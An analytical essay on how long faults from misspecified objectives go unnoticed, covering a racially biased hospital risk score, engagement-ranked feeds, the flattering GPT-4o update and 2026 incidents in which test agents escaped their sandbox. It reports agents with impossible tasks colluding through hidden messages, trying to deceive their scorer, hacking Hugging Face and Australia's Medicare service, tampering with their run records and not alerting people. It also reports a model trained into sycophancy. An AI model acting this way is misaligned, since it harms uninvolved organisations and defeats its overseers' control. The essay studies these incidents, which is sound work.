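Repeating a task exposes only mistakes that vary between runs, so it can miss a mistake that a product makes for every customer. Three cases give some idea of how long such mistakes can last outside the laboratory: software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, the ranking of posts on social media, and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The hospital software had the narrowest task of the three, but its fault probably went unrecognised for years, while OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update within days.

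### A health score that measured spending

Many US health systems give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used data from an academic hospital to study one of the largest of these tools.

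The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care. As a proxy for need, it predicted each patient's medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Spending was a convenient proxy because insurers already record it and sicker people usually cost more. The software did not use race.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty may explain part of the gap, since even insured patients can lack transport or time off work. The researchers also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to how doctors perceive them.

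A perfect forecast of spending can therefore select the wrong people. In an invented example, insurers spend $2,500 per chronic condition on White patients and $2,000 on Black patients, and the programme admits everyone with predicted spending of at least $10,000. Even if every forecast is exactly right, a White patient qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five.

The hospital's real figures were similar. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software's cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups.

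### The effect of changing the target

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the hospital put forward automatically. To estimate the share without the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. The data cover about 100,000 patient-years (one patient for one calendar year), so the top 3% is about 3,000, and the change would move roughly 860 places from White to Black patients.

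Real software probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same data with different targets. The table describes the patients each predictor placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share who were Black | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
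|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged and found more of the illness, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might therefore prefer to predict spending, which the researchers call reasonable because cutting costs was one of the programme's goals. As with the insulin simulator, how faulty the proxy looks depends partly on whose objective is treated as the intended one.

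The software also referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to doctors for a decision, so doctors could have corrected some of its errors. They removed only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been chosen.

### Why the fault needed linked records

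A doctor who looked at one patient's score could not tell that an equally ill patient of another race would have scored higher. Checking the scores against later spending would not have revealed this either, because the algorithm forecast spending accurately, and a test that measures the same proxy as the training can't show what is wrong with the proxy. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries used this kind of check when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

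To find the fault, the researchers had to link each score to the patient's race and to evidence of illness that did not depend on spending. They used diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results from electronic health records. Outside researchers can rarely do this because companies keep their algorithms and predictions private.

Researchers had known for at least two decades that US health care spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The health records were also available within the hospital, but the comparison had not been made.

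Obermeyer and colleagues do not say when the software came into use or when they first told its manufacturer about the problem. The scores date from 2013 to 2015, and the researchers submitted their paper in March 2019, after contacting the company. The software was therefore probably in use for at least three years before they told the manufacturer, and possibly for much longer.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The reduction came from a test on existing data, and the paper describes an improved product only as a goal. The study did not measure how many people became sicker or died because they missed a place.

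The case also influenced policy debates. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that Congress asked a federal health agency in 2020 to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. The agency also asked the public for evidence. A review limited to algorithms that use race as an input would miss the spending score, which did not use race. Another later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, uses the same case to study how the choice of input data, as well as the choice of target, affects which patients a program selects.

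### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

Social media platforms rank posts mainly by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Whether this proxy is misspecified depends on the intended objective. Engagement may be a good proxy if a company wants only advertising revenue, but it can fail if the company wants to show people what they value, because people also react to posts they would rather not see.

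Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which favoured posts likely to start conversations between users, is a well-known example. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of such a change, because they would need to see what the same person's feed would have contained under a different ranking.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each one, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

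The table shows the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
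| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If a measure follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations means that the average tweet the algorithm selects scores higher than about 59% of the chronological ones. The differences are modest for a single tweet, but a regular user sees thousands of tweets.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's internal experiments, the same algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. A company that measured only usage would have seen an improvement, much like the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model with four attributes.

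Ranking by what users say they want also has faults. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but most of the change came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with many more might do better.

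### Replies that count more than likes

Later work suggests that the weights given to different kinds of engagement may be part of the problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. They compared the values people said they held, such as caring or tradition, with those expressed in posts. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

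The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies contribute to this. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a rough illustration, suppose a user makes seven replies and 93 likes. At that weight, the replies contribute 189 points and the likes 93, so arguments could determine two thirds of the score. If the algorithm then shows the user more posts to argue with, the pattern would reinforce itself. The researchers have not tested this explanation with a causal experiment.

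Users also underestimated the mismatch. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own. People could see every post in their feeds but not the posts the algorithm had ranked lower.

### The dispute over polarisation

These audits are good evidence that the rankings change what people see. It is much less clear whether the rankings also make people lastingly more hostile to their political opponents. Researchers call this hostility affective polarisation, and often measure it by asking people to rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees and taking the difference.

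Experiments run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found no effect. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave people a chronological feed for up to three months. In another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers substantially reduced how much content people saw from sources that shared their politics.

Experiments that directly targeted hostile or divisive posts found small effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, raised or lowered the number of hostile political posts that 1,256 X users saw over ten days. The difference between users' ratings of the two parties changed by about two degrees on a feeling thermometer. People who saw more of these posts also felt angrier and sadder straight away.

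In a much larger and longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted posts such as constructive arguments or reliable news. Together they reduced the gap between the parties' ratings by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown in the United States by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

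The effect on the study's full index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than 30 seconds a day, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect of changing a whole platform could be larger.

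Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for the null results. In 2023, they randomly assigned US users (about 5,000, according to the University of St.Gallen) to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. For example, these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who were already using it.

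Gauthier and colleagues think the effects persisted because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following these activists afterwards. If this explanation is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss an effect that began when people first used it, and withdrawing a bad ranking would not undo all its effects. But the study found no detectable change in partisanship, and a shift in political opinion counts as damage only if it conflicts with some intended objective.

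Other evidence is also mixed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalising a ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarisation. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that digital media may increase perceived polarisation more than actual polarisation.

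Measured effects on hostility therefore range from none to about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The experiments can't measure the total effect, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else keeps writing for the usual algorithm. If people have learned from years of engagement ranking to write angrier posts, a chronological feed will contain those posts too.

### Recognising a problem without correcting it

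It is hard to say how long the problem with engagement ranking took to detect, because it has no clear starting date and people still disagree about its size. Platforms have known for some time that engagement is an imperfect measure, and many already survey users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that such surveys can even help retain users.

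Platforms still rank content mainly by engagement, partly because they have much more data on clicks than on survey answers. Those that sell advertising also have a reason to avoid changes that might reduce the time people spend on them. Damage continues after detection until somebody corrects the problem, and if the problem earns money, the wait for a correction may be much longer than the wait for detection.

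### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI was much faster to recognise and withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the model with a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

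Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 in users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The preferred answer changes once the weight passes one third. A developer who tested several small increases separately could find each of them harmless and still get a model that flatters users by combining them. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is a misweighting. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

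The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problem, and a small group of users liked the new version. But the user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. Part of the testing therefore had the same flaw as the proxy, as with the spending score.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not specifically tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on good metrics over a few people's unease and released the update.

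The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognize the problem and about five to withdraw the update fully.

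Users played a large part in the withdrawal of the ChatGPT update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that it followed their complaints. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. OpenAI also listed user feedback among the signals it had monitored over the weekend.

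In its first post on the problem, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used the faulty version. OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm, but some replies could have been dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. This example shows that such replies were possible, but not how often they occurred or whether they harmed anyone.

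OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing. These are the company's own accounts of its mistakes and remedies, so they are more reliable about dates than about whether the remedies worked.

The three-day delay applies only to this sudden increase in flattery. Users could compare the April update with the ChatGPT they had used earlier that week. A milder tendency could have been present in earlier versions for months without provoking the same reaction.

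### Does visibility explain the delays better than complexity?

| | Spending score | Engagement ranking | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Future medical spending | Predicted clicks, replies and other reactions | A mixture of rewards, including users' ratings |
| Reach | Millions of patients | Billions of users across platforms | Up to 500 million a week |
| Who found the problem | Researchers with linked health records | Platforms, critics and researchers | Users and OpenAI |
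| Detection delay | Probably three years or more | No clear starting date | About three days |
| Correction | Tested, with a new version planned | Partial | Withdrawn within about five days |
| Damage measured | Sicker patients missed places; effect on health unknown | More hostile posts; effect on polarisation disputed | None |

In these products, flaws took longer to catch when the task was simpler. The spending score, which turns one year of insurance claims into one number, took the longest, and the chatbot, which can answer almost any question, took the least time. Environment complexity is harder to judge, since the score was simple but the health system that generated the spending was complex. A designer who considered only the software would have missed why equally ill people cost different amounts.

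Visibility explains the difference better, if a failure counts as visible only when one person can recognise it from one result, without seeing what other people got or what the system left out. Users could often recognise the flattering replies this way. Everyone who uses social media can see their feed, but users could recognise its failures only partly, as their mistaken beliefs about the values it promoted suggest, and problems with the ranking have persisted for years. Patients could not recognise the spending score's failure at all.

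Suppose a chatbot as complex as GPT-4o advised women to ask for salaries 3% lower than those it suggested to equally qualified men. Each user would see a reasonable figure. If this explanation is right and visibility matters more than complexity, the fault should last far longer than the flattery did, until somebody compared thousands of conversations.

Early detection also doesn't guarantee low exposure. Three days with 500 million users is at most 1.5 billion user-days. If the spending score had affected only the 3.7 million patients in the manufacturer's dataset for three years, the total would be about 4 billion patient-days. These totals are close even though one fault lasted hundreds of times longer. They don't show which did more damage, because a flattering answer and a missed place in a care programme are very different harms.

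Three cases are too few to show that visibility causes faster detection. The GPT-4o update was also more sudden than the other faults, reached users who could complain publicly, and was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the previous version. Any of these could explain the short delay. A factor unrelated to the delays that ranks the three cases without ties still has a one in six chance of matching their order, so about two out of a dozen such factors would match.

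Like the catalogues of failures in games, these cases leave out faults that nobody has noticed. To compare complexity with visibility properly, researchers would need to know when many failures at similar companies began and when each was recognized, including failures that companies found in their own records and never announced.

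## Incidents with AI agents connected to outside systems

Incident reports on AI agents give some of these dates, occasionally to the minute, because agents leave detailed records of what they do. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score.

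### A test that some agents could not pass honestly

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each task names a target program and a flaw that the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The intended objective was to measure this skill, but OpenAI's scoring apparently checked only whether the flag was right, not how the agent got it.

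Some of the tasks are impossible because the named flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That figure may be lower than the developers' estimate because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route.

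Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research reconstructed the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials left exposed online and several software flaws.

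Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in these messages. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is consistent with the benchmark results in which exploit rates rose as tasks became harder to solve honestly. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange when allowed to reason for longer, though a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the messages.

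### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking in, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive a check that, according to METR, OpenAI had not set up.

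The agents turned to Hugging Face partly because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or runs were the main motive for about 30.

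OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions. Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account is more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the two motives overlapped, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

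### When it began and when people recognised it

Sources give different start dates because they date different events. METR's account starts with the test runs that OpenAI launched on 7 July. OpenAI's starts on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet, and the earliest actions that Hugging Face recovered are from 9 July. The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced similar behaviour back to training runs in May.

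| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible training task tries to get past its restrictions and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the open internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of a shared internal service |
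| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably the attackers |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and 73 days from the first attempt in May, to recognise that its agents were the likely source.

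Both figures may overstate how long the behaviour went unseen, because OpenAI arguably detected it on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders that day traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The responders evidently did not recognise how serious the behaviour was, and OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

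Hugging Face reacted faster, cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the attack began. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

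OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update within days because users complained, but these agents had no users to complain. Anyone who read the agents' records could have found explicit descriptions of what they were doing. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

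A later incident suggests that fast detection isn't enough. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has tested these allegations.

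### What the attack cost

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, and it reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The agents also misused an account and a rented computing environment that belonged to customers of two other companies.

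The damage could have been much worse, because one agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete running machines at Hugging Face. It did neither, noting the ethical risk in its reasoning, but it kept using the stolen credentials. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to investigate the intrusion and replace its exposed credentials, but there is no public estimate of the cost.

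OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. No published figure gives the cost of either pause.

OpenAI is also searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million for a month. The search covers all the potential incidents under review, so only part of this cost comes from the Hugging Face attack.

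### How much was due to the objective

The scoring gave agents with impossible tasks no reason to admit failure, because an agent failed whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on American press reports, attributes this finding to Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. Knox thinks this was probably one cause of the behaviour.

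If a pass scores 1 point, a failure scores 0, and cheating on an impossible task has a 5% chance of working, then cheating scores 0.05 points on average and honesty scores 0. Subtracting a point for each failed attempt to cheat would lower the average for cheating to 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points, making honesty the better choice.

This explanation is incomplete because ExploitGym was a test, and the agents weren't being trained on its scores. They had presumably learned earlier to look for shortcuts. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that contributed to the main model. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. This is direct evidence that misspecified objectives rewarded similar conduct in training,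 but it doesn't show that a model trained without those rewards would have left Hugging Face alone.

An experiment by Anthropic makes the link more plausible. Financiarul reports that after the company repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment in order to get the right answers.

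Faulty isolation allowed the agents' cheating on a test to become an attack on another company. Without internet access, they could have tampered with the test and OpenAI's own systems, but not with Hugging Face's. In another untested allegation, California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

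The agents' capability also mattered. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model.

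The agents disregarded their instructions to use only the named flaw. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part or limited what they did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. The test was the same, so impossible tasks and weak scoring were evidently not enough to make such behaviour common. The result is preliminary. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

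The blame can't be meaningfully divided into percentages. If the attack required an incentive to cheat, a way out of the environment, enough skill and a disregard for instructions, removing any one of them would have prevented it. The effect of complexity can't be isolated either, because the runs were long, the agents had many tools and could reach one another, and the environment was connected to the outside world. Nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks in a properly closed environment, which would show how much of the harm came from the outside connection.

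### What the investigators could and could not examine

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of the text themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

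The agents had also tampered with parts of about 7% of the records. All the tampering the researchers found was small in scale and looked like testing, but they could not rule out more skilful changes.

OpenAI set the terms of access, which limited the researchers to seven agreed questions. They could not run the main research model or assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

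Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it saw were from 7 July or later. On either account, the researchers could not examine the training runs in May, which matter most for deciding whether misspecified rewards taught the agents to behave this way.

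METR also acknowledges a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare files

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April, so up to four months passed before the public learned of the breaches, though Anthropic may have recognised them sooner.

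Nobody has shown that a misspecified objective caused these breaches. If a company tells a model to break into a practice target and accidentally gives it access to a real one, the model can do what it was asked and still harm an outsider, even if the score suits the intended test perfectly.

In the third case, in June, an OpenAI agent was looking for public data on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent did not get the data through the normal route, so it used a flaw in a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, to open non-public files. Australia's prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*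 (2026).

TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as the date OpenAI discovered the breach. Government documents from November give firmer dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent opened the files on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, and the agency saw the email the next day.

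OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the breach and another 29 to report it. Services Australia learned of it after 84 days. The delay in recognising the breach matters because OpenAI could stop its agent, and the delay in reporting it matters because only Services Australia could fix its service. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach, and that it should have told those affected much sooner.

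A misspecified objective may have contributed. If the agent was rewarded for a correct figure however it got the figure, that reward would resemble one for moving a box with no penalty for breaking the vase in its path. But OpenAI has not published how it scored this task, so there is no evidence that the scoring favoured breaking in. The agent may have carried over a habit from other training, or may not have recognised the limits of its access.

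| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known breach | 11 July | As early as April | 19 June |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | By 30 July | By 12 August |
| Delay for the developer | 9 days | At most three or four months | At most 54 days |
| Delay for the affected organisation | About 2 days | Not known | 84 days |
| Evidence of a misspecified objective | Weak scoring, and rewards for cheating in training | None | None |

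The Hugging Face attack was by far the largest of the three, which probably helped people notice it. Hundreds of agents worked on it at once, and the company detected the intrusion itself. The Medicare breach was small and involved a single agent. Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

### What incident reports can show

A good incident report can establish that a failure happened, when it began and when people noticed it. The Hugging Face reports show that agents pursuing a test score can harm an uninvolved company. They can't show how often this happens, because calculating a rate requires the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 0.08% in 100,000 runs, but 0.00008% in 100 million.

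The number of incidents is uncertain. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. These figures count different things, since one incident can affect several organisations and losing control of an agent does not always lead to a successful attack.

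The number of reported incidents also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. If OpenAI finds more incidents as it works through its 50 petabytes of data, the total will rise even if its agents have stopped misbehaving. A company that doesn't search its records may report nothing and appear safer.

Counting the agents in an incident does not give a general rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority. But of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. The agents shared discoveries and assigned work to one another, so their decisions were not independent, and the attack is closer to a single failure than to 700 separate ones.

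Detection delays from recent incidents are also biased towards short ones, because reports leave out breaches that nobody has noticed yet. If an agent opened private files in June 2026, a report written that November can include the breach only if somebody found it within about five months. US hospitals had used the spending score for years before researchers reported its fault, but these agents have not existed long enough for anyone to observe a delay like that.
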